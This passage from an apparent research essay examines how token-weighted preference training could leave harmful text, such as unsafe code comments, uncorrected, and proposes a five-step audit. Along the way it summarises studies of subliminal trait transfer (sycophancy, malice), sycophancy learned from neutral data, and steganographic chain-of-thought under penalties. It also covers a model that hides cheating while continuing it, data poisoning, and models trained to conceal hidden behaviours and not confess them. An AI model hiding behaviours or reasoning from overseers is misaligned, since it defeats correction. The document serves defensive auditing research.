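The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores. Most pairs have nothing to do with Spanish, but many correlate slightly with the instruction, and thousands of slight correlations in the same direction add up. A student trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. Unlike the number lists, the selected pairs also have this effect on students from other model families.

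In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this method to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs for sycophancy and another 25,000 for malice towards humans. Training on each set with DPO strengthened the intended trait in five student models, four of them unrelated to the scoring model. Random pairs from the same dataset had less effect.

Token weights would change the hidden signal as they change the margin, by multiplying each $b_t$ by $w_t$. Suppose each of the 200 tokens in a chosen response has a $b_t$ of 0.005, and each of the 200 in the rejected response has $-0.005$. The score is 2.0, and a mask that keeps 30% of the tokens reduces it to 0.6. But SePO gives each selected token about 3.3 times the usual weight, which brings the score back to 2.0. A signal spread evenly over the tokens would therefore keep its full strength after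 masking. If the signal is concentrated in a few tokens, its strength after masking depends on whether the estimator selects them.

A hidden effect can also occur without anyone selecting pairs to produce it. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied the public training process of OLMo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). They asked models factual questions, told them their correct answers were wrong, and counted how often they gave in. OLMo gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

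The main cause was which models wrote the training answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model wrote better answers but gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and reversing their labels produced 0.6%. Yet Blank, Ying and colleagues found no example in the data of an assistant abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs did little to reduce the effect, and six other preference methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

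These results show that the signal is spread over many pairs, but they don't show how it is distributed over the tokens within each answer. A token weighting could weaken the signal, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, and the developer would have no example of sycophancy to check the weights against.

### Weights that pass on a trait

The weights themselves could also carry a hidden signal. In TIS-DPO, the estimated reward $r_t$ compares two models trained on opposite labels. When $r_t$ is small, the weight is about $1 + r_t$ in a chosen response and $1 - r_t$ in a rejected one. Training pushes chosen tokens up and rejected tokens down, so in both cases the weighting adds an upward push, relative to plain DPO, of $r_t$ times the push on a full-weight token.

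If the two models differ in some hidden trait, part of each $r_t$ reflects that trait, whereas a trait they shared equally would cancel out of the ratio. The weights would then favour tokens that fit the differing trait in both answers, even if every weight stayed close to 1 and looked harmless. The OLMo experiment suggests how this could happen by accident. Training on its normal and reversed labels produced models with sycophancy rates of 35% and 0.6%, and TIS-DPO also trains its two estimating models on normal and reversed labels. On such data, the weights might well add to the sycophancy that DPO already causes. This is an inference from the formulas, and no published experiment seems to have measured it.

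*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) provides related evidence from online training in which a judge scores whole answers. The student wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored each attempt. The student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 set-ups. The shifts were small. A shift of the size that Kim and Choi give as a guide makes one animal's name about 7% more likely relative to another. Removing only the difference between the judges' scores removed the effect. Numerical feedback can evidently carry a trait without any text from the judge, but Kim and Choi didn't test token weights.

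### Why offline training can't search for gaps

These students learned patterns that were already in the data or the feedback, without trying to hide anything. Adaptation is a different problem, in which harmful content moves to places where the penalty is weak.

In offline training with fixed token weights, the model can't search for low-weight places to put unsafe advice, because the training answers are fixed and no update can reward it for trying a new position. The harm can still end up mostly in low-weight text. Suppose a model gives unsafe advice in the main text of 10% of its answers and in the code comments of another 10%. If training reduces these figures to 1% and 8%, comments contain almost 90% of the remaining harm, even though they are safer than before. That final share alone would make it look as if the model had learned to move unsafe advice into comments.

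### How penalized content could move

The argument that online training could move harmful content into low-weight text needs five premises:

| Premise | Support |
|---|---|
| The model sometimes puts the harmful content in low-weight text | Likely if it already writes such text occasionally |
| Something in training rewards the content | Plausible, but depends on the judge |
| The reward exceeds the weakened penalty | Possible under some weight formulas, but not under others |
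| The weight stays low as the content moves | Depends on the estimator, and untested |
| Penalties on other text don't suppress the content as well | Uncertain, with some evidence against it |

The first premise doesn't require the model to plan. If the model puts the unsafe advice in a comment once in 1,000 answers, and training samples eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, about 80 of those answers will have the advice in a comment. Training can't reinforce such answers if the model never writes them.

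The second premise matters because, if nothing rewards the advice, a weak penalty makes it disappear from comments more slowly but doesn't move it there. The reward could come from a judge that gives higher scores to thorough answers and counts any troubleshooting tip as thoroughness.

The third premise depends on whether the weight reduces only the penalty or the reward as well. Suppose, as a simplification, that the advice earns a reward of 0.5 for thoroughness and a penalty of 1 for being unsafe, that comments have a weight of 0.22, and that an answer without the advice scores 0.

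| Place of the advice | Weight reduces only the penalty | Weight reduces reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Main text, weight 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Comment, weight 0.22 | +0.28 | −0.11 |
| Nowhere | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, training favours answers that put the advice in a comment. In the second, it favours answers without the advice, because the comment receives little of the penalty but also little of the reward. D2PO, ConfPO and AAO apply the same rule to both responses, so they resemble the second case. GAW-PO lowers weights only in rejected responses, which is closer to the first. TIS-DPO can be even worse, because a token that its estimator wrongly rates as good gets a high weight in a chosen response and a low one in a rejected response.

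A judge that overlooks comments could cause the same shift under plain DPO, so finding harmful advice in comments after online training wouldn't prove that the token weights were responsible.

The fourth premise would fail if developers regularly retrained the estimator on the model's new answers and the estimator learned to recognize the advice in comments. ConfPO also recomputes its token weights, but it tends to stop penalizing a harmful comment once the model routinely writes it.

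*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that penalizing particular wording can lead a model to express the same content in other ways. This supports the general idea of displacement, that content can survive a penalty by changing form. The paper doesn't show that content moves to low-weight tokens. That claim is an inference from the formulas and premises above.

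### Pressure that spreads to other text

The evidence against the fifth premise comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes "feedback spillover", in which penalizing content in a model's final output also makes it rarer in the reasoning, partly because the output and reasoning are correlated and partly because the same parameters produce both. Reasoning that gets no direct penalty is much like a masked comment, so spillover may make penalized content rarer in comments too.

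It is unknown whether displacement or spillover would be stronger under token weighting. Spillover should help most when the comment repeats, in similar words, advice that training penalizes elsewhere. It should help least when the advice appears only in comments, because there is no heavily weighted version for the penalty to act on.

Spillover can also stop a model from mentioning a problem that is still there. The same source gives the example of a model that stops mentioning cheating in its reasoning but continues to cheat. In the Python script, the advice in the comment is the harm, so removing it is an improvement. But if the code switches off certificate checking and the comment only describes this, removing the comment leaves the user with the same unsafe code and no warning.

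## How to audit a weighting scheme

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for checking whether low token weights leave harmful text uncorrected. The five steps proposed below combine tests that researchers have used for other purposes, but nobody has tried them together. Steps 1 and 2 need only the training data and the token weights, steps 3 and 4 need extra training runs, and step 5 tests the finished model.

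### What weighting studies have tested

An audit matters more because the studies that introduced these methods did not look for harm in ordinary answers. Most ran no safety test, and the others mainly tested responses to openly harmful requests.

| Method | What the tests covered |
|---|---|
| TIS-DPO, AAO | Openly harmful requests, with a classifier judging the answers |
| PORT | 100 safety prompts, after training on flipped labels |
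| W-DOOR, Alignment-Weighted DPO | Jailbreaks |
| TI-DPO | Knowledge, mathematics, code, truthfulness and instruction-following |
| D2PO | Chat, mathematics, reasoning and truthfulness |
| ConfPO, SePO, Selective-DPO, AttentionPO | General requests and similar benchmarks |
| SparsePO | Reasoning, instruction-following, summarization and dialogue |
| GAW-PO | Mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering |

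A model can pass a test of harmful requests by refusing, and a refusal contains no code comments or closing tips, so the test can miss harmful content in those places. To evaluate TIS-DPO, Liu and colleagues scored answers to harmful requests for safety and answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness, so an unsafe tip in a helpful answer could pass both tests. They also asked GPT-4 which of two answers was "more helpful and safe", but a single verdict on a whole answer doesn't show whether the last line affected it.

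### Step 1: Record the weights

The auditor calculates the weights for a few thousand preference pairs and records the lowest weight, the share of tokens with a weight of exactly zero, and the average weight by position and type of text. The auditor keeps separate records for chosen and rejected responses. Useful text types include explanations, working code, code comments, disclaimers, closing remarks and single digits. If the scheme rescales its weights, the auditor should record the rescaled values. ConfPO and SparsePO change their weights during training, so the auditor needs to record them at several points in the run.

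These records can reveal errors that barely change benchmark scores. Huang and colleagues found that the first token of an answer received 8.25% of the attention in Llama 3 8B Instruct, about 30 times an equal share. Because language models tend to give the first token a lot of attention whatever it is, the researchers reset its weight to the average. When they put the excess weight back, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 60.8% to 61.1%, and the Arena-Hard score fell from 52.1% to 51.6%. Only the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation scored out of 10, fell more clearly, from 7.19 to 6.93.

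Huang and colleagues also published a list of the tokens with the highest average weights. A safety audit needs a list of the text with the lowest weights. Yang, Lin and colleagues argue that if a model trained with TI-DPO reinforces a bias, the token weights make the source detectable. That is plausible when the biased words have high weights, but a reviewer who looks only at high-weight tokens will miss biased words with low weights.

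### Step 2: Compare harmful spans with other text

Next, the auditor needs a detector that marks harmful spans, such as a sentence or a comment. The detector should not share labels or training data with the weight estimator, because both could then miss the same harm. Zhu and colleagues criticize TIS-DPO partly because its extra models may generalize wrongly.

The detector doesn't necessarily need access to a model's internals. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied models that became broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data, and looked for the examples that contributed most to the misalignment. A black-box harmfulness score could identify such examples, as could methods that estimate each example's effect on the model.

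An auditor can start with Liu and colleagues' GPT-4 check, but should ask for the passages that could hurt someone who followed them instead of the words that make a response harmless. An average weight means little by itself. In the best version of TIS-DPO, the words that GPT-4 listed had an average weight of 0.947, which seems unremarkable, but they ranked well above most other tokens in the same response. The auditor should therefore compare the weights of harmful passages with those of other text of the same type.

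The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a detector marks 400 spans of equal length in rejected responses:

| Type of text | Harmful spans | Their mean weight | Mean weight of other text | Share of other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and code | 300 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 80% |
| Code comments | 80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Closing tips | 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 10% |
| All | 400 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 100% |

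Overall, the harmful spans have slightly higher weights than other text, so an auditor who looked only at the bottom row would approve the scheme. But harmful comments get 40% of their usual penalty, and harmful closing tips get 30%. The comments' low weights are probably due to the estimator giving low weights to comments in general, so a minimum weight for comments might be enough. The estimator gives harmful closing tips half the weight of harmless ones, which suggests that it has learned to treat bad tips as good, although with only 20 spans the difference could be chance.

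The mean weight can also hide differences within a span. If the detector marks a whole comment, the auditor should check the weight of the decisive words, such as "verify=False", as well as the average. Harmful spans in chosen responses need the same check, but there the problem is a high weight rather than a low one, because it teaches the model to produce the harmful content.

### Sampling low-weight text by hand

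Any detector will miss some harm, so people should also read a random sample of low-weight spans. If a fraction $p$ of the spans is harmful, the chance that a sample of $n$ spans contains at least one harmful span is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For this to be at least 95%, $n$ must be at least $\log 0.05/\log(1-p)$, which is roughly $3/p$ when $p$ is small.

| Share of spans that are harmful | Spans to read |
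|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The calculation assumes that readers recognize every harmful span. If they miss one in five, the sample needed to detect a 1% rate rises from 299 to 373. Finding no harmful spans in a sample of 299 is still consistent with a rate of just under 1%, or almost 600 harmful spans in a dataset with 60,000 low-weight spans.

Random sampling works reasonably well for common accidents but badly for planted data, because an attacker may not need more poisoned examples in a larger dataset. To find one of the roughly 50 poisoned examples in *The 'Sure' Trap*, a reader would have to check about 60 examples in the dataset of 1,000 and about 600 in the dataset of 10,000. If 50 were still enough for the attack in a dataset of 100,000, the reader would have to check about 6,000.

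Those figures also depend on a reader recognizing the poison. The single words of agreement in that experiment look harmless however many someone reads. Grouping examples before sampling would help more. An auditor could collect answers or phrases that recur across unrelated prompts. If all 50 planted examples fall into a group of 2,000, a sample of 119 from that group has a 95% chance of including at least one.

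### Step 3: Insert planted tests

A low weight doesn't prove that harmful text will survive training, because penalties on related text may make it rarer anyway. To check whether it survives, the auditor can run a planted test, which involves inserting known harmful text into the rejected responses but not the chosen ones, then training one model with the weighting scheme and another with plain DPO.

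The harmful text should appear in code comments, in boilerplate such as disclaimers, and at the ends of answers, with some in the main explanation for comparison. Each place needs a different harmful tip, because penalizing a tip in explanations could also reduce the same tip in comments and hide the gap between the two places. Rotating the tips between places in repeated runs would show whether a result depends on the place or the tip.

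The auditor then measures the probability of each tip in new contexts before and after training, and calculates how much of the usual correction remains:

$$\text{remaining correction} = \frac{\log p_{\text{before}}-\log p_{\text{weighted}}}{\log p_{\text{before}}-\log p_{\text{DPO}}}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives an unsafe comment a probability of 0.2 before training, 0.002 after plain DPO and 0.08 after weighted training. The comment's log-probability falls by 4.61 under plain DPO and by 0.92 under weighted training, so about 20% of the correction remains. If the figure for the same tip in the main explanation is close to 100%, the weighting has left the comment largely uncorrected.

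The test is informative only if the model sometimes writes the tip before preference training, so the auditor may first have to train a copy of the model to write it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure to create models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users. One of its methods fine-tuned a model on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

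Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess to the behaviour. They trained some models only to imitate answers that revealed nothing. They trained others with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate good and bad examples, and used the confessions as bad examples. The KTO models confessed less often, and the researchers conclude that explicitly penalizing mentions of the behaviour is important. Masking those mentions would remove this kind of penalty, although the experiment didn't involve token weights.

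The number of planted pairs affects the result when the estimator learns from the same data. With 6,000 planted pairs, a TIS-DPO or SePO estimator would probably learn that the tip is bad and give it a high weight, but it might not do the same for a harm that appears in 30 pairs. The auditor should therefore test with a realistic number of planted pairs, and also with weights from an estimator that was not trained on the tip.

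Harmless substitutes, such as advice to use a made-up setting, are safer to train on. They are good enough for testing position rules like D2PO's, which ignore content, but are a poor test of an estimator that is supposed to recognize harm.

GAW-PO needs one more test because it lowers weights only in rejected responses. The auditor can put the same disclaimer in both responses of a pair. Plain DPO should leave the disclaimer's average probability roughly unchanged, so a clearly larger rise under GAW-PO is probably due to the weighting.

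### Step 4: Train matched models

If a finished model gives harmful advice in comments, the weights may not be the reason. The labels could be wrong, or the total penalty could be too weak. Matched training runs can separate these explanations. They use the same data, starting model and settings, and differ only in the weights:

| Run | Weights |
|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 for every token |
| Equal | The scheme's average weight for every token |
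| Shuffled | The scheme's own weights, in random order within each response |
| Scheme | The scheme's own weights in their usual places |

Suppose the scheme leaves more harm in comments than plain DPO does. If the equal run leaves as much harm as the scheme, the cause is probably a weaker penalty overall. If the equal and shuffled runs both leave less harm than the scheme, the scheme is putting its low weights on the wrong tokens.

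Dutulescu and colleagues' test of GAW-PO's mean weight is a good model for the equal run. Their random run is less exact because they drew new weights uniformly between 0 and 1, a wider range than GAW-PO's own weights cover. Some random weights were therefore much closer to zero than any real one, and the wider spread could explain part of the drop in scores. Shuffling avoids this problem because it keeps the same set of weights. It would also have avoided the apparently negative random weights in TIS-DPO's test.

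ConfPO's comparison with randomly chosen tokens is close to shuffling the weights, but it measured only general quality. An audit has to compare harm in comments, boilerplate and endings.

An audit takes considerable but not prohibitive computing time. Dutulescu and colleagues needed about 40 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model once on 209,000 pairs, and 63 GPU-hours to calculate the weights once. Training four versions three times each would take about 540 GPU-hours, including calculating the weights. Rare harms also require many test answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 2,300 answers from each version.

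A smaller model would use less compute, but its results may not apply to the larger one. Paulo and colleagues found that scores for harmful training examples transferred between model families but worked best on the model that produced them.

### Step 5: Read whole answers from the finished model

The last step is to test the model on ordinary requests where harmful advice could plausibly appear, such as long scripts, installation instructions, diet plans and questions about medicines. The answers should be as long as those real users get. A person or an automated judge then has to check the whole of each answer, including comments, disclaimers and the last sentence.

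Automated judges need a separate question about comments, because a judge trained to ignore persuasive comments could also ignore dangerous ones. A safer approach is to extract the comments and closing remarks and ask the judge whether following each one could cause harm, with the rest of the answer as context.

Ordinary sampling may rarely reach the harmful text, so auditors can supply the beginning of an answer and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. In the certificate example, they would supply 200 tokens of clean Python and the words "# If the upload fails," and count how often the model recommends switching off the certificate check. Comparing this rate with the rate in answers without the prefill shows whether training made the model less likely to start the comment, less likely to finish it with that advice, or both.

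This kind of testing works best when the auditor knows what to look for. AuditBench shows how much harder a blind audit is. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI investigator a limited budget and ten guesses at the behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

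Another tool came from a 2025 auditing study by Marks and colleagues. It makes a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal information that the model withholds as an assistant. The tool reached 53.2% when a second model generated the inputs.

The investigator's success also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded up to 86.6% of the time on models trained on documents that described the behaviour. The tool helped only modestly on models trained on example conversations, and that gain largely disappeared when the models had also been trained with KTO not to confess. Preference data resembles the example conversations more than the documents, so a blind audit of a preference-trained model may well be hard. But a model that has only retained a bad behaviour hasn't been trained to hide it, and the investigator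 reliably found behaviours such as flattery that appeared in ordinary answers.

Ready-made tests can miss the harm in question. When the investigator also received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool, its overall success fell to 30.9%. It identified excessive deference in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without the summaries, but it identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 37, down from 60. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so they are unlikely to reveal bad advice at the end of a Python script.

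### Tracing harm back to training data

If step 5 finds harmful answers, data attribution methods may show where they came from by estimating how much each training example contributed to them. The evidence for these methods is mixed, and few of the experiments involve preference training.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced RepT in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*. RepT compares a harmful answer with every training example. It summarizes each example by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient with respect to that state at the first token of the answer. They fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions mixed with a small amount of harmful data. For Llama 2 7B, 98.8% of RepT's 250 highest-ranked examples were harmful, compared with 24.0% for the best alternative. On backdoor data, the figures were 99.8% and 7.2%.

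RepT may still miss harm that comes late in an answer, because the first token of a script with an unsafe comment looks like the first token of any other script. The method can score individual tokens using the gradients of the whole answer, but only in examples that the first stage has already selected. An auditor could try building the summary from the gradient at the harmful passage instead, though nobody seems to have tested this.

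Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a case from real preference data. During DPO training, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal states, identified the training examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behaviour.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that probes, gradient methods and AI judges did no better than removing examples at random for most behaviours it studied. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the documents didn't make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often. The methods did work when the researchers mixed clearly misaligned data into benign data, and an AI judge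 performed best.

Attribution therefore seems more useful when a behavior comes from a distinct set of harmful examples than when it is a habit with many sources. The unsafe Python comment could have come about either way. If the model learned it from 30 preference pairs, attribution might find them, but if the model learned it from thousands of forum posts in pretraining, searching the preference data would not find the source.

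Attribution can also help check the labels, which matter as much as the weights because a full weight corrects nothing if annotators never notice the harmful comment. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) deliberately flipped labels to favour longer or more sycophantic answers, then estimated how much each pair influenced a set of trusted examples. This detected the biased labels better than any baseline method. The trusted examples have to target the bias being checked, so an auditor would need pairs that differ only in a harmful comment or ending.

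### Remedies and what they cost

If the audit finds a gap, developers can change the weights, add another loss or change the data. The table shows how four remedies affect a harmful token in a rejected response, assuming the scheme originally gives the token a weight of 0.1. Each figure is the token's penalty at the start of training as a share of its penalty under plain DPO.

| Remedy | Penalty | Main cost |
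|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | None |
| Weight floor of 0.25 | 25% | More penalty on useful text |
| Unweighted safety loss at half strength | 60% | Safety labels, and more penalty on useful text in those pairs |
| Forced weight of 1 on flagged spans | 100% if flagged, 10% if missed | A reliable detector |
| Removing the whole pair | 0% | The model loses the lesson |

A weight floor is the easiest fix to add and needs no detector. It also guarantees a minimum penalty, though a small one, for harms nobody anticipated. If the scheme rescales its weights, the floor has to apply after the rescaling.

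Even a modest floor can change some schemes substantially. With a floor of 0.25, about 74% of D2PO's total weight in a 500-token answer would fall after token 69, compared with about 25% without the floor, so little of the original decay would remain. A floor of 0.05 would leave about 27% of the weight after token 149, which keeps more of D2PO's design but offers much less protection. GAW-PO already has a floor of about 0.27 and still improves on equal weights, so a floor doesn't have to cancel the benefits of weighting.

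An unweighted safety loss keeps the token weights for general quality and adds ordinary DPO on pairs labelled for safety. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the added loss and both losses use the same pair and the same $\beta$, a rejected token's penalty at the start of training is $0.5\,\beta\,(w_t+\lambda)$, so even a masked token gets some penalty. W-DOOR is a partial precedent because its loss on the harmful answer is unweighted. But the added loss also penalizes the good code around an unsafe comment, which token weighting was meant to avoid. Limiting the added loss to safety pairs keeps this damage small, but the loss then corrects only the kinds of harm in those pairs.

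In rejected responses, setting the weight of flagged spans to 1 corrects the comment's weight and leaves the code's weights unchanged. False alarms do little damage there, since the text gets the penalty it would have had under plain DPO. In chosen responses, flagged spans should get a weight of zero. Any harmful text that the detector misses keeps its low weight, and in online training the model could drift towards harmful text that the detector doesn't recognize. The audit also needs a different detector from the one used in training, because the same detector would flag the same spans, whose weights have already been corrected.

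Developers can go further and build pairs around the harmful passage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes preference training for an agent that operates web pages. A separate checker marks each step as a pass or a fail, and each preference pair compares a passing action with a failing one from the same page state. The label therefore applies to one decision rather than a long series. For the Python script, the prompt would contain the code up to the comment, the chosen response would be the next line of code, and the rejected response would be only the comment, with no good code to take weight away from it. This takes more work because developers need two continuations from the same point and a checker that can identify the worse one.

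Removing every pair that contains dangerous text before training can do harm. When the dangerous text is in the rejected response, training on the pair teaches the model to avoid it, and deleting the pair has the same effect as giving it no weight. Filters should therefore target mislabelled pairs and pairs with dangerous text in the chosen response.

Filtering doesn't always reduce a model's abilities. *Concept Influence* (2026) studied ways to find training data that makes models behave maliciously. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on a public set of conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38% to 67%, but also raised harmful outputs by about 2%. According to the project's summary, training on only the safest 5% of the data matched the full dataset's capability and kept malicious behaviour substantially lower. The simple filter behind that result sometimes failed completely on mathematics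 data, which was unlike the text it was built for. A filter developed on conversations could have the same problem with code comments, so developers should test it on planted comments before relying on it.
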